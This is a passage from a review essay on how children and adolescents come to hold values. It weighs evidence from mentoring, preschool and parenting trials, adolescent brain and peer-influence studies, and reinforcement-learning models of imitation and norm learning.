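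Kosse and colleagues tried to work out why the programme succeeded by dividing its effect into three parts:

total effect = a · (increase in the kindness of adults close to the child) + b · (increase in sociable activities) + everything else

The offer of a mentor raised the first quantity by 0.55 standard deviations and the second by 0.40. Kosse and colleagues attribute about 40% of the effect to the mentor's kindness, 20% to activities such as conversation and board games, and the rest to things they did not measure. They found no effect on patience or willingness to take risks, traits in which mentors hardly differed from mothers. This fits the idea that the children were copying their mentors.

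The percentages are less reliable than the overall effect because the researchers assigned the offer of a mentor at random, but not how kind each adult was. Their estimate relies partly on the fact that kind mothers tend to have kind children, which could be due to genes. A kind mentor may also notice and praise a child's kindness more often, so the 40% could include reinforcement as well as imitation.

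### Preschool and views of fairness

*The Effect of Early-Childhood Education on Social Preferences* (Cappelen, List and colleagues, 2020) tested whether early education changes what children consider fair. Families in and around Chicago Heights, Illinois, had entered a lottery when their children were three or four. Some children got a place at a full-day preschool for at least nine months. In a second group, the parents attended fortnightly classes on teaching their children at home and could earn up to $7,000 a year for attendance, homework and the child's test results. A third group got neither.

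The researchers found 302 of the children again at ages six to eight, about three and a half years after they had started. In the first task, children divided ten coins between themselves and another child. They gave away 42% on average, and neither programme made a clear difference. In the other three tasks, they divided stickers between two other children, so they gave up nothing themselves.

Preschool seemed to make children more egalitarian. In one task, a coin toss gave one child ten stickers and another none, and the participant could move stickers between the two. The comparison group left an average split of about 6.7 to 3.3, and the preschool group about 6.1 to 3.9. The classes for parents instead made children more likely to choose a larger total over an equal split. When the options were two stickers each or a split of six and one, 57% of children whose parents had attended classes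 chose six and one, compared with 42% of the comparison group.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest that preschool teachers settle quarrels by making children share and take turns, while the parents may have concentrated on the child in the programme and justified this as efficient. This fits the finding that preschool mainly affected children without siblings, while the parents' classes mainly affected those with siblings. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is not strong. The effect in the coin-toss task fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, and with two programmes and four tasks, one of the differences may well be due to chance. If the results hold up, they show that upbringing can change a child's idea of fairness without making the child more generous.

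### Separating the ingredients

All these programmes change several things at once. Parents who learn to praise their son also shout less, which sets a better example, and they may spend more time playing with him. A mentor offers approval, an example, affection and conversation. Preschool also puts a child among twenty or so other children.

Warmth is particularly hard to separate from reward, because affection may matter in itself or may only make a parent's praise more rewarding. BOLD's *More is not always better* describes a popular "golden couple" approach, in which parents first build a warm relationship through play and then use praise and mild discipline. Leijten and colleagues found that courses with relationship-building had larger effects than those without it when children already had behaviour problems, but not when the courses were meant to prevent them.

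Trials that compare a parenting course with a waiting list can't settle whether reinforcement, innate dispositions or imitation shapes children's values, even if the course works. They test the course as a whole and can't separate the effects of its parts. For example, Joussemet, Mageau and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of the How‐to Parenting Program on Child Mental Health*, randomly assigned 293 parents to a waiting list or to a course on supporting children's autonomy, giving them structure and building a good relationship.

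A factorial trial could, by using a separate lottery for each ingredient. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, it needs about

number of families = 4 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

or 784 families for an effect of 0.2. The same 784 families can serve for all five ingredients, because about half of them receive each one. Five separate trials would need 3,920. Finding out whether one ingredient works better in combination with another would take more families, and Leijten and colleagues report that designs of this kind are rare in research on parenting.

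A good first trial would be a mentoring programme in which all the mentors spend the same time with the children and are equally friendly. Half the mentors, chosen at random, would give money to charity in front of the child, and the other half would give in private. A second random draw would decide whether each mentor thanked the child warmly for kind acts or made no comment. Years later, researchers would measure how much the children shared when alone. If only the thanks mattered, the result would favour an account like Pope and Turner's, in which smiles reinforce kindness. If only the example mattered, a smile detector would explain little of the result, though a child might still find it rewarding to resemble someone she admires.

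### Why twin studies can miss such effects

A programme can succeed even if the shared environment explains little of the variation between children, because a trial measures how much the programme changes the average child, not how much it adds to the differences between children. If a proportion p of families do something that raises a trait by d standard deviations, it accounts for roughly p(1 − p)d² of the variation in that trait.

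| Families who do it | Effect of 0.27, as in the mentoring trial | Effect of 0.47, as in parent training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 5.5% |

Even if half of all families used a method as effective as parent training, it would account for only about one-twentieth of the differences between children, and a twin study with a few hundred pairs could easily miss an effect that small. A mentor who befriended only one twin would not count as shared environment, because the friendship would make the twins less alike.

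The families in the most successful trials also differed from the average family in having a child with serious behaviour problems, or less money, education or time. Kosse and colleagues found that mentors helped most where the mother was less prosocial or spent less time on sociable activities with her child. Most parents may already provide enough praise, affection and good example that more makes little difference, which would explain why courses offered to all parents achieve so little.

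## Studies of adolescents, rewards and peers

As children grow up, their parents control less and less of what rewards them. A girl of fourteen spends most of her day with other teenagers, who may laugh at remarks her parents scold her for. Harris thought that such peers form a person's lasting habits. The brain's response to reward also seems to change at about this age. If values grow out of internal reward, they should be especially changeable in these years.

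### The dual-systems account

Teenagers are more likely than children or adults to binge drink, commit crimes and have serious car accidents. Strang, Chein and Steinberg (2013), in *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking*, attribute this to two brain systems that mature at different speeds. One, centred on the ventral striatum deep in the brain, responds to rewards and to signs that a reward is coming, and becomes more sensitive around puberty. The other, mostly in the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, restrains impulses and keeps maturing into the twenties. For some years, teenagers are therefore strongly drawn to thrills while their ability to resist them is still developing. In the Q-learning formula, the greater sensitivity to rewards would amount to a larger r for the same event.

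*Around the World, Adolescence Is a Time of Heightened Sensation Seeking* (Steinberg, Icenogle and colleagues, 2018) found that sensation seeking, the appetite for new and exciting experiences, peaked at 19, while self-regulation levelled off between 23 and 26. The pattern was similar in most of the 11 countries studied, and Galván suggests that hormonal and brain changes common to all adolescents may explain it. But 19 is several years after puberty, so hormones cannot be the whole explanation. The study also compared people of different ages, so some of the differences between them may come from growing up at different times.

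*An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency* (Murray, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) avoided that problem by following 1,522 young people in Zurich. The table gives their averages. The first two scores run from 2 to 8, and delinquency is how many of seven kinds of offence, such as shoplifting, fare dodging and assault, a person admitted to committing in the past year.

| Age | Sensation seeking | Self-regulation | Delinquency |
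|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.69 | 6.05 | 0.83 |
| 13 | 4.24 | 5.41 | 1.15 |
| 15 | 4.40 | 5.26 | 1.19 |
| 17 | 4.25 | 5.34 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 5.61 | 0.90 |

Sensation seeking rose and fell roughly as the theory predicts, though only by about half a standard deviation. Self-regulation fell in the early teens, when it should have risen slowly. Murray and colleagues then grouped the participants by how they had changed. Only 7.4% combined a large imbalance with a clear peak in delinquency. Another 38.7% had a slight imbalance and committed few offences, and the rest had no imbalance and committed hardly any. When the researchers analysed girls separately, no group fitted the theory. They measured each trait with only two questions, so the scores are crude, but the theory seems to describe a minority of boys much better than teenagers in general.

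The largest American project on the subject, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, has so far been less helpful than one might hope. It has followed 11,878 children since they were nine or ten. *Impulsivity during adolescent development* (Gebru, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 longitudinal analyses of its data. Children who described themselves as impulsive were more likely to try alcohol or have mental health problems later, but the links were generally modest, and laboratory tests of self-control gave less consistent results. Only two of the 51 analyses modelled how impulsivity itself changed as the children grew, which is the evidence most needed to test a theory about two timetables.

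### Scanning the response to reward

The best evidence of a change in the brain comes from the Netherlands, where researchers scanned 299 people aged 8 to 27 and had scans of 254 two years later. The nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, responded most strongly to rewards in adolescence. Changes in this response were correlated with changes in testosterone and in how keenly people said they pursued rewards.

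Other studies have conflicting results. Van Duijvenvoorde (2015) lists some that found a stronger striatal response in adolescents, some that found a weaker one and some that found no difference. *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants* summarises one study in which 27 adolescents aged 11 to 14 were less sensitive than 51 young adults to how much money was at stake.

Using money as the reward may be part of the problem. Money is rewarding only to people who have learned what it buys, and people of different ages may have learned this to different degrees. In *Children and adults differ in how primary and secondary incentives modulate valuation*, Veselic, Smid and colleagues (2026) offered 51 adults money or juice, and 39 children aged 7 to 12 juice or points they could exchange for prizes. Money affected the adults more than juice did, even though they had been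 asked not to drink for four hours, whereas the children responded about equally to points and juice. Points are not quite money, and the study included no teenagers. Still, an age difference in the response to winning £5 could reflect what £5 means to people of different ages, even if the reward system itself does not change.

Scans are also inconsistent from one occasion to the next. Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack (2024), in *Impact of analytic decisions on test–retest reliability of individual and group estimates*, took three samples of people who had repeatedly done the same task for money in a scanner, and analysed the scans in 240 ways. Even the best analysis gave a typical reliability of only 0.43 to 0.55, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Low reliability hides real connections, because

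observed correlation = true correlation · √(reliability of the scan · reliability of the other measure)

Suppose the response to reward truly correlates at 0.40 with changes in teenagers' values. If the scan has a reliability of 0.5 and the values questionnaire 0.8, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.25, which a study of 30 teenagers would usually fail to detect. Averages for whole age groups are less affected by this problem, so the Dutch finding may well be right. It is much harder to find out whether values change most in the teenagers who respond most strongly to reward.

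### With friends watching

Teenagers take many of their risks when they are with other people. In *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making* (2005), Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg tested whether the presence of peers itself makes a difference. They randomly assigned 306 people to do a set of tasks either alone or with two others of their own age. In a driving game, players had to decide how long to keep going after a traffic light turned yellow. Driving further earned more points but risked a crash. Players aged 13 to 16 scored about twice as high on risky driving with peers in the room as alone. Those aged 18 to 22 scored about 50% higher with peers, and adults aged 24 and over drove the same either way.

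Friends in the same room can egg a player on, so Chein, Albert and colleagues (2011), in *Peers Increase Adolescent Risk Taking*, put them in the next room. They scanned the brains of 14 adolescents, 14 people aged 19 to 22 and 12 older adults playing a similar game, with money for finishing quickly. In some rounds, two friends watched on a monitor. Between rounds, the friends spoke over an intercom and mentioned that they had predicted how the player would do, but they had been told not to encourage any particular choice.

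Only the adolescents ran significantly more yellow lights when their friends were watching, although the difference between the age groups in this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). Having friends watch also increased activity in the adolescents' ventral striatum and in their orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to judge what things are worth. Regions involved in self-control were more active in adults than in adolescents, but their activity did not depend on whether friends were watching. Chein and colleagues concluded that friends make risks feel more rewarding without changing self-control.

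This would be a good example of a social situation changing internal reward, but the study included only 14 adolescents. The ventral striatum can also respond for reasons other than reward, and Chein and colleagues could not completely rule out that the adolescents were more uncertain or distracted when they had an audience.

Later experiments suggest that the effect of being watched by peers depends mainly on what those peers seem to want. *Effects of peer observation on risky decision-making in adolescence* (2022), a meta-analysis of 53 reports with more than 5,000 participants, found that observation by peers increased risk-taking by 0.16 standard deviations, which means the average watched teenager takes more risks than about 56% of unwatched ones. The effect was significant only when the peers expressed a liking for risk. Likewise, in *Driving Under the Influence of Risky Peers*, adolescents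 crashed far more often with passengers who liked risk and told them what to do.

Other people's presence can also make teenagers more careful. Lorenz and Kray (2022), in *Explore with Me*, had 184 young people aged 8 to 18 pump up a virtual balloon that earned them more as it grew but could burst. With peers watching, they took fewer risks but explored more. According to *The Influence of Different Kinds of Incentives on Decision-Making and Cognitive Control*, the extra risk-taking among peers disappears if the group includes a slightly older adult, or if the player's mother or an unknown adult is present.

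Comparisons with younger children also fit poorly with the dual-systems account. Ivy Defoe and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of age differences in laboratory risk-taking in 2015. *Heightened adolescent risk taking*, a review that builds on it, reports that adolescents took more risks than adults but no more than children. In tasks that let players opt out of the gamble, they took fewer risks than children. If a surge in reward sensitivity made people reckless, adolescents should have taken more risks than children did. One explanation for adolescents' greater risk-taking outside the laboratory is that they have more opportunities than children, such as access to cars and alcohol.

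### Friends who laugh, and friends one chooses

Thomas Dishion, who worked with Patterson, looked among friends for the kind of process that coercion theory describes in families. In a study published in 1996, he and his colleagues filmed nearly 200 boys aged 13 and 14 as each talked with a friend, and recorded whether the pair were talking about breaking rules or something ordinary, and whether the other boy laughed. When both boys had a record of delinquency, talk of stealing or annoying teachers tended to get a laugh. When neither had one, the boys laughed at ordinary talk and mostly let talk of rule-breaking drop. The more a pair laughed at rule-breaking relative to other topics, the more they talked about it, as the matching law predicts. Dishion called this deviancy training. It predicted an increase in delinquency over the next two years, even after the researchers accounted for how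 delinquent the boys already were.

Laughter is an external reward that adults don't control, and it comes within a second of the remark, far sooner than most punishments for the act itself. But a boy who laughs at a story about shoplifting often has one of his own to tell, so he is also setting an example. *When Being Bad Feels Good*, a review of positive emotion in antisocial behaviour, describes the theory as combining reinforcement with imitation for this reason. The boys had also chosen their friends, and one who was already drifting towards crime may have looked for someone who would find his offences funny.

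In 1999 Thomas Dishion, Joan McCord and François Poulin reported on a programme that had randomly assigned some high-risk teenagers to groups that taught self-control. Compared with the controls, those in the groups later smoked more, and their teachers reported more delinquent behaviour. But when Bahr Weiss and colleagues reviewed group treatments for antisocial young people in 2005, they found little sign that such groups generally do harm. Perhaps the effect depends on whether the leader can stop the members from entertaining each other.

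For ordinary friendships, researchers separate influence from choice by following whole networks. They ask every pupil in a school year who their friends are and, say, how much they drink, and repeat the questions some months later. If two drinkers become friends, that counts as choosing someone similar, which researchers call selection. If two pupils are already friends and the sober one starts to drink, it counts as influence. Because a lot can happen between surveys, a computer model fills the gap with many small steps. In each step, one pupil may gain or lose a friend, or move up or down one level of drinking. For drinking, the model says that

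odds of moving one level, compared with staying = exp(β · gain in similarity to friends + other causes)

and a second equation describes how similarity affects the choice of friends. Suppose drinking has five levels and similarity runs from 0 to 1, so that a step towards all one's friends adds 0.25. If β is 2, the step becomes exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times as likely relative to staying put. If β is 0, friends resemble each other only because of selection or other causes.

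Ivaniushina and Titkova (2021), in *Peer influence in adolescent drinking behavior*, combined studies of this kind and found medium to large effects of influence, equivalent to 0.25 to 0.70 standard deviations. Such models make it unlikely that teenagers resemble their friends only because they picked similar ones, but they do not rule out every other explanation. For example, two friends may both start drinking because one friend's brother buys the beer.

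### Approval for giving

The same processes can make teenagers kinder. In a 2016 experiment by Jorien van Hoorn and colleagues, 197 adolescents aged 12 to 16 divided tokens between themselves and their group while other young people seemed to be watching online. Participants gave more when the spectators approved of generous choices and less when they approved of selfish ones. *Peer influence effects on risk taking and prosocial decision making in adolescence* suggests that adolescents may be particularly sensitive to their social surroundings, for better or worse. If a stronger response to reward makes approval more rewarding, what adolescents learn will depend on what their friends approve of, so the response itself would not push them towards any particular value.

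Peers may, however, influence each other more by example than by approval. *A meta-analysis of susceptibility to peer influence effects in adolescence* (2025) combined 79 reports of experiments on risk-taking, prosocial and antisocial behaviour, with more than 9,500 participants. Peers had a considerable effect overall (0.47 standard deviations). It was larger when adolescents had seen their peers do something than when the peers were merely present or had given feedback. This is evidence for imitation over external reward, but the feedback usually came from people the participants would never meet, whose approval matters less than a best friend's.

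### What they care about, and what they do in company

Adolescents who take more risks or give more away in front of friends may or may not have changed their values. Reinforcement learning allows for both possibilities, because "at a yellow light with friends in the car" and "at a yellow light alone" are different situations in the Q-learning formula. An adolescent could learn to enjoy recklessness with friends and caution when alone, as shard theory would predict.

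The adolescents in the scanning experiment took extra risks as soon as their friends were watching and drove like everyone else when alone, so the change would have required hardly any learning. Since a mother's presence also removes the effect, the driving games are much better evidence about what teenagers do around other people than about what they care about.

Experiments that end with a private question better show whether peers change adolescents' views or only what they say in front of others. In 2006 Geoffrey Cohen and Mitchell Prinstein had 43 boys aged about 17 discuss in an online chat room what they would do in various situations. The boys thought the others were from their school, but the researchers had written the others' answers, which favoured aggression and risk. The boys moved towards these answers, especially when the others appeared to be popular. Those who had met the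 seemingly popular boys still gave more aggressive and risky answers after leaving the chat room, when they believed that nobody else would see their answers. So they had not just been trying to impress the others, although the change may not have lasted beyond that day.

Giletta, Choukas-Bradley and colleagues (2021) combined 60 longitudinal studies and found that peers' behaviours and attitudes predicted later changes in a young person's own. The effect was small (0.08) and about the same for many kinds of behaviour and attitude, so peers influence attitudes as well as conduct. The effect was stronger over shorter periods.

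A small effect can add up while a friendship lasts, and fade afterwards. Suppose half of a girl's departure from the average on some attitude carries over from one survey to the next, and that her friends are always one standard deviation above average. If each interval adds 0.08, her attitude will settle at

0.08 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.16

standard deviations above average. If she then moves to another school and makes average friends, half of this will be gone by the next survey. For a value to last under these assumptions, something has to keep supporting it, such as new friends who share it or her own satisfaction in living by it.

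Jolien Van der Graaff and colleagues followed 497 Dutch adolescents from age 13 to 18 and asked them every year how much they felt for people in trouble. Girls' concern stayed about the same, while boys' concern declined until the middle of adolescence and then recovered. Physically more mature boys also reported less concern than other boys. This could mean that hormones alter the reward function, so that a friend's relief is temporarily less satisfying. It could equally mean that boys who look like men learn not to admit to feeling sorry for people. Because the study relied on self-reports, it can't distinguish between these explanations.

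The most striking evidence of lasting change comes from people at the end of adolescence. In the 1930s Theodore Newcomb studied the students of Bennington College, a small women's college in Vermont where most students came from wealthy Republican families and most teachers were liberal. In the presidential election of 1936, 62% of first-year students preferred the Republican candidate, compared with about 15% of students in their last two years. Newcomb also followed individual students and saw them become more liberal. The women were still more liberal than other women of similar background when researchers interviewed them again in the early 1960s and in 1984.

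The students had long since left the people who changed them, so they had evidently done more than conform. But many had married liberal men and made liberal friends, who could go on rewarding the same opinions. The result therefore fits both Byrnes's picture of adults who keep learning and the idea that people form values in youth and then keep them.

Newcomb found that liberal students enjoyed more prestige at Bennington, so a newcomer could expect approval to reinforce liberal opinions. She also heard these opinions from older students every day and could imitate them without any reward. But students who stayed closely attached to their families tended to change less, although they heard the same opinions and could have earned the same approval. Identity, in the sense of which group a student wanted to belong to, therefore seems to have mattered too. In Cohen and Prinstein's study, boys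 similarly responded more to popular schoolmates than to unpopular ones who gave the same answers.

The wish to be a certain kind of person can make people stop doing what others do. Jonah Berger and Chip Heath sold charity wristbands to students in one university hall and, a week later, to students in a neighbouring hall with a reputation for being studious and uncool. About a third of the first group then stopped wearing theirs, a far larger share than in a hall on another part of the campus. If the students had simply been imitating others, they would have kept wearing them. However, the study measured wristband wearing rather than values, and the students may have feared teasing, which would be an external punishment.

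Explanations based on identity and internal reward can be compatible. A girl who admires the older students may find it rewarding to think that she resembles them, just as a boy who left a toy robot alone may have enjoyed thinking of himself as good. But her reward would have to depend on whom she admires, and no one has described how the brain computes such a reward.

In ABCD analyses that Gebru and colleagues reviewed, children with more rule-breaking friends later had poorer impulse control but did not seek more sensation. Chein and colleagues found almost the reverse when they scanned teenagers' brains during a driving game, where friends altered the response to reward but did not affect self-control. Both findings can be true, because the scans captured effects over minutes and the ABCD analyses covered years. But the difference makes it risky to infer from a teenager's brain activity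 during a game how friends will affect her character.

A better study would measure values and conduct separately and for longer. In *Teacher knows best*, 270 adolescents rated how good acts such as recycling were, and how likely they were to do them, before and after seeing what peers or teachers thought. Researchers could repeat both ratings in private a year later, when many of the pupils had new classmates, and also record how the pupils behaved. They would also need a suitable measure of reward. *The role of neural reward sensitivity* uses ABCD's scans to study parents' family values and children's later prosocial behaviour, but those scans record the response to money. To test whether teenagers come to care about whatever wins their friends' approval, researchers should measure the brain's response to that approval.

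## Can imitation and norm learning be described as reinforcement learning?

A girl may come to like what her friends like because they smile when she agrees with them, or because she sees what they choose. Researchers have written both explanations as formulas and tested which predicts people's choices better. In most of these experiments, adults chose between symbols that paid money, so the results are better evidence about how copying could work than about how children acquire morals.

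### Copying in a formula

For a single choice with no later consequences, the Q-learning formula reduces to

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

As before, Q is the estimated reward for an action, r is the reward that just followed it, and α is the speed of learning. The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old estimate.

Suppose a girl's Q for sharing is 0, and she sees an adult share three times with no visible result. Direct reinforcement cannot change her estimate, because she has not acted. The review *Developmental Changes in Learning* uses the same formula for vicarious reinforcement, with r as the reward that the other person receives. The girl sees no reward, so r is 0 and her estimate stays at 0. But if her brain treats each observation as a reward of 1, and α is 0.2, her estimate rises to 0.2, then to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36, and then to 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.488.

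A different rule leaves Q unchanged and only makes her more likely to copy, on her next turn, what she has just seen. Suppose she would otherwise share half the time, and each time she sees someone share, that probability moves a fifth of the remaining distance towards 1. After three observations, it is 74%.

To compare the two rules, we need a way to turn values into choices. A common one is

probability of sharing = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (Q for sharing − Q for keeping)))

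where β measures how closely choices follow values. The table assumes that β is 2, that Q for keeping stays at 0, and that sharing brings the girl no reward of any kind.

| Chance that she shares | Observation changes her values | Observation only biases her next choice |
|---|---|---|
| First choice after watching | 73% | 74% |
| Alone, after sharing once | 69% | 50% |
| Alone, after sharing ten times | 53% | 50% |

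The rules are almost impossible to tell apart while the adult's example is fresh. Once the adult is gone, the bias disappears after one choice, while the changed value fades only as the girl learns that sharing brings her no reward. Rushton's schoolchildren remained more generous two months after watching an adult give, which fits the changed-value rule much better.

In a simpler kind of learning, seeing someone share becomes a cue to share. *Social learning through associative processes* points out that this kind of response does not occur when the learner is alone, so it could not explain private generosity.

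### Experiments that compare the rules

*The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) tested such rules on two groups of adults, 24 in one experiment and 44 in another. Participants chose repeatedly between two abstract symbols, one of which won points more often. Between their own choices, they saw which symbol another player had picked, but not whether it had won. They thought the other player was a fellow participant, but a computer made the choices. It picked the better symbol 80% of the time when simulating a skilled player and 20% of the time when simulating an unskilled one.

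The researchers compared four models. In the first, people ignored the other player. In the second, what they saw biased only their next choice. In the third, they worked out the other player's preferences and used them as a guide. In the fourth, each choice they observed raised the value they gave that symbol, as if it had earned them a reward of 1. When the other player was skilled, the fourth model fitted best. The second model failed because observations influenced people beyond their next choice. When the other player was unskilled, the model in which people ignored that player fitted best. The fourth model also fitted best in data from another 302 people.

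People had recognised the unskilled player without seeing any results. Najar and colleagues suggest that people trusted a player more each time the player chose what they themselves already thought best. This works for adults who are earning their own points, but a small child has few moral opinions to judge her parents by. The model also starts with no imitation, which the researchers admit is unrealistic when imitation is a learner's main source of information.

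The term "pseudo-reward" implies more than the results show. A person who has seen someone choose a symbol might get an extra reward from choosing it, value it more, or just have a stronger tendency to pick it. Najar and colleagues acknowledge that a single-step task cannot distinguish these possibilities.

One way to distinguish imitation from reinforcement learning is to check whether the supposed reward has the other effects of a reward. Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, reasoned that if agreeing with others is rewarding, people should also come to like whatever happens to accompany agreement. They had 359 American adults gamble online in groups of three. In each round, everyone chose one of two shapes, then saw the others' choices and what each shape had paid. Both shapes also took on a colour that depended on whether the player had won and whether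 the others had agreed.

Players were more likely to stick with a losing shape if both of the other players had chosen it too. They did not come to prefer the colours that accompanied agreement, though in the first study they did come to find the colours that accompanied winning more pleasant. A model in which players simply copied each other predicted their choices better than one in which agreement was rewarding.

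This is evidence against the idea that conformity always depends on reward. However, money had only a small effect on how much people liked the colours, and no clear effect in a group that played for charity, so the test could easily have missed a weak social reward. Agreeing with two strangers about a meaningless shape is also unlikely to please anyone as much as a mother's smile pleases her daughter. The result is compatible with Najar and colleagues' result, because the copying model also keeps a running record of what others chose. Watching others seems to have a lasting effect, but that effect may not be a reward.

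Brain scans had suggested otherwise. *The neuroscience of social conformity* describes a study in which people rated faces and then saw the ratings a group had supposedly given. When the ratings differed, activity fell in the nucleus accumbens, the reward region from the Dutch scans. The strength of such signals predicted whether people moved towards the group's opinion. Mauter and Liljeholm object that the surrounding area also responds to new or unpleasant things, and that later research failed to find a signal common to social and other rewards.

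Few of these comparisons include children. In *Observational reinforcement learning in children and young adults*, Rodriguez Buritica, Eppinger and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 29 children aged 8 to 10 and 30 adults aged 18 to 20. Participants learned which of two symbols usually won, sometimes after seeing another player's choice and its result. Seeing the result made this vicarious reinforcement, so the study could not test whether another player's choice acts as a reward when its result is hidden.

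Children and adults benefited about equally from watching, and their learning rates did not differ reliably. But the children's choices depended less strongly on the values they had learned, with a median β of 1.13 compared with 2.18 for the adults. If one option is worth 0.5 more than the other, these medians correspond to a 64% chance that a child picks it and a 75% chance that an adult does. If the same holds for sharing, a child may care about it as much as an adult does but act on it less consistently.

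Even if copying is not itself rewarding, people may learn from rewards whom to copy. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) reports six experiments, with 1,941 people in total, in which the rewards people experienced changed how they learned from others. In simulations, the same process produced familiar strategies, such as copying the majority. A tendency to copy adults could likewise come partly from earlier rewards, as one explanation of over-imitation supposes.

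A more direct proposal is that the brain rewards a successful match. Triesch (2013), in *Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding*, suggests that a learner first builds a model of what a tutor's behaviour looks or sounds like. The better this model fits the look or sound of the learner's own behaviour, the more reward the learner's brain produces. A baby who has often heard "ball" would enjoy saying something close to it, even alone in her cot. Bandura had already suggested that children reward themselves for copying, and this proposal adds a specific mechanism, though it is still a hypothesis. It is better at explaining how children copy sounds and movements than how they come to care about fairness.

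### From copying actions to adopting ends

Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, objects that because the symbols in the study by Najar and colleagues won points, seeing someone choose one may only have suggested that it was a good way to win. The participants would then have learned how to win points without acquiring a new goal. The same question arises about the girl who watches an adult share. She may conclude that sharing benefits her in some way she can't see, or she may come to want other people to have their share.

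Rigoli finds better evidence of new ends in experiments with children aged three to five. At first, getting a plastic disc for each correct response did not improve the children's performance on a task. They then saw other children receive discs, but could not see how those children earned them. Afterwards, the discs did improve their performance. Nobody had exchanged a disc for anything, so Rigoli argues that the children had adopted what they took to be the other children's goal.

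This experiment is the most relevant here because it tested young children with discs that had no obvious use. But the children may have wanted the discs only because others had them, or because they guessed that the discs were a sign of approval. In either case, a motive they already had would have become attached to a new object. Wanting discs is also very different from wanting things to be fair.

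Ends can also arise through conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes rewarding because it has often come before a reward. Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a visual cue meant sugar water was coming, then made them associate the sugar water with sickness. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. They had apparently come to want the cue for its own sake, since the sugar water no longer attracted them.

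The result supports shard theory's claim that reinforcement can create a concern that no longer depends on the reward that formed it, but it does not show that such a concern lasts forever. Animals gradually stop working for a cue that no longer comes with any reward. In related experiments, a response that had stopped sometimes returned in a new place, so the learning may remain after the behaviour stops. Rigoli notes that nobody has properly tested this for acquired rewards.

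It is even less clear how an abstract value could form in this way. Rigoli imagines someone who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents. Their brain might infer that these actions all show respect for tradition, and then pursue that in new situations. Rigoli calls the idea speculative. If it is right, reward gives the person several specific concerns, but a further process, generalisation, turns them into a principle.

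### Reading other people's goals and messages

Copying is a poor strategy when other people want different things. A boy who hates olives should not choose the same covered dish as his father, who loves them. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* used slot machines to study this problem. Participants watched other people whose tastes they had learned, and a participant who copied someone with opposite tastes would end up with the least attractive prizes. The alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which means using people's actions to infer what they want or expect to get.

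This kind of inference lets a child apply what she saw to new situations. If she realises that her mother divided the sweets so that everyone would have some, she can do the same with a cake or with turns on a swing. A higher Q for handing over sweets would not help her decide what to do with the cake. In Najar's experiments, the model that inferred preferences did worse than the one that changed action values, but the participants could learn from their own winnings and did not need to predict the other player. People may well use both methods.

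Children can also treat praise as information. In *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues distinguish between a teacher who gives rewards that a learner will try to maximise and one who signals which actions are right.

Suppose a father says "good girl" whenever his daughter puts a toy in its box and says nothing when she takes one out. If she only wanted as much praise as possible, she would keep taking the same toy out and putting it back. He could prevent this by scolding her whenever she took a toy out, as long as the scolding was at least as unpleasant for her as the praise was pleasant. If she instead understands the praise as "yes, that is where it goes", she puts the toys away and stops, and he doesn't need to scold her.

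In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier paper on the same question, people trained virtual animals in two experiments, and their feedback fitted the second idea better than the first. Similarly, *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicated the same message.

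These experiments concern how people teach and what they expect punishment to do, and do not show how children learn. But the idea helps explain why calling a child helpful had a different effect from praising the same act. Children still need a motive, however. A girl who knows exactly what her father means still has to care, and she may care because his approval feels good.

### Norms, with or without a special mechanism

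Approval could also have spread norms long before anyone could state them. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* gives two arguments for this. First, approval and disapproval let people learn with less harm and delay than trial and error. A scolding may make a child cry as she reaches for a poisonous mushroom, but eating it could kill her. A farmer may wait months to find out that a technique was bad, but a more experienced neighbour can show disapproval immediately. Second, people with a good reputation found it easier to get partners for hunting and raising children, so evolution probably favoured those who responded to approval.

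Both arguments require people's interests to be at least partly aligned, because otherwise the neighbour's frown might be meant to mislead. The paper suggests that early group hunting met this condition, because everyone was there when the meat was divided and had a reason to object if one person took too much.

This is a plausible account of how norms could spread without an inborn mechanism for learning them, but it offers no new data. It defines a norm as a regularity in behaviour and leaves open how people internalize one. It more easily explains why a boy stops grabbing food than why he thinks nobody ought to grab it.

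Heyes explains children's protests at puppets by ordinary learning, and explains imitation the same way. On this view, babies start with an interest in people, a tolerance of their company, some broad biases in attention and general ways of learning. Imitation and the ability to read minds then develop through contact with others. If this is right, reward could help to build the ability to imitate, so imitation and reinforcement are not entirely rival explanations. But the reward function still needs a social part, because an inborn interest in people goes beyond a taste for sugar.

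In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews doubt that a single mechanism lies behind all norms. They think theories based on reinforcement learning, on prediction, on shared goals and on inborn mechanisms may each be right about some norms, and that the mix of mechanisms may differ from person to person. They recommend starting with patterns of conformity that social pressure helps maintain, then finding out what sustains each one.

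A boy who waits his turn for the slide could have any of four motives, which Westra and Andrews take from work by Theriault and colleagues. He may assume that the others know how things work there, he may want praise, he may feel obliged to do what the others expect, or he may believe that pushing in is wrong. Only the last is clearly a value in the ordinary sense. He could also start with one motive and later acquire another.

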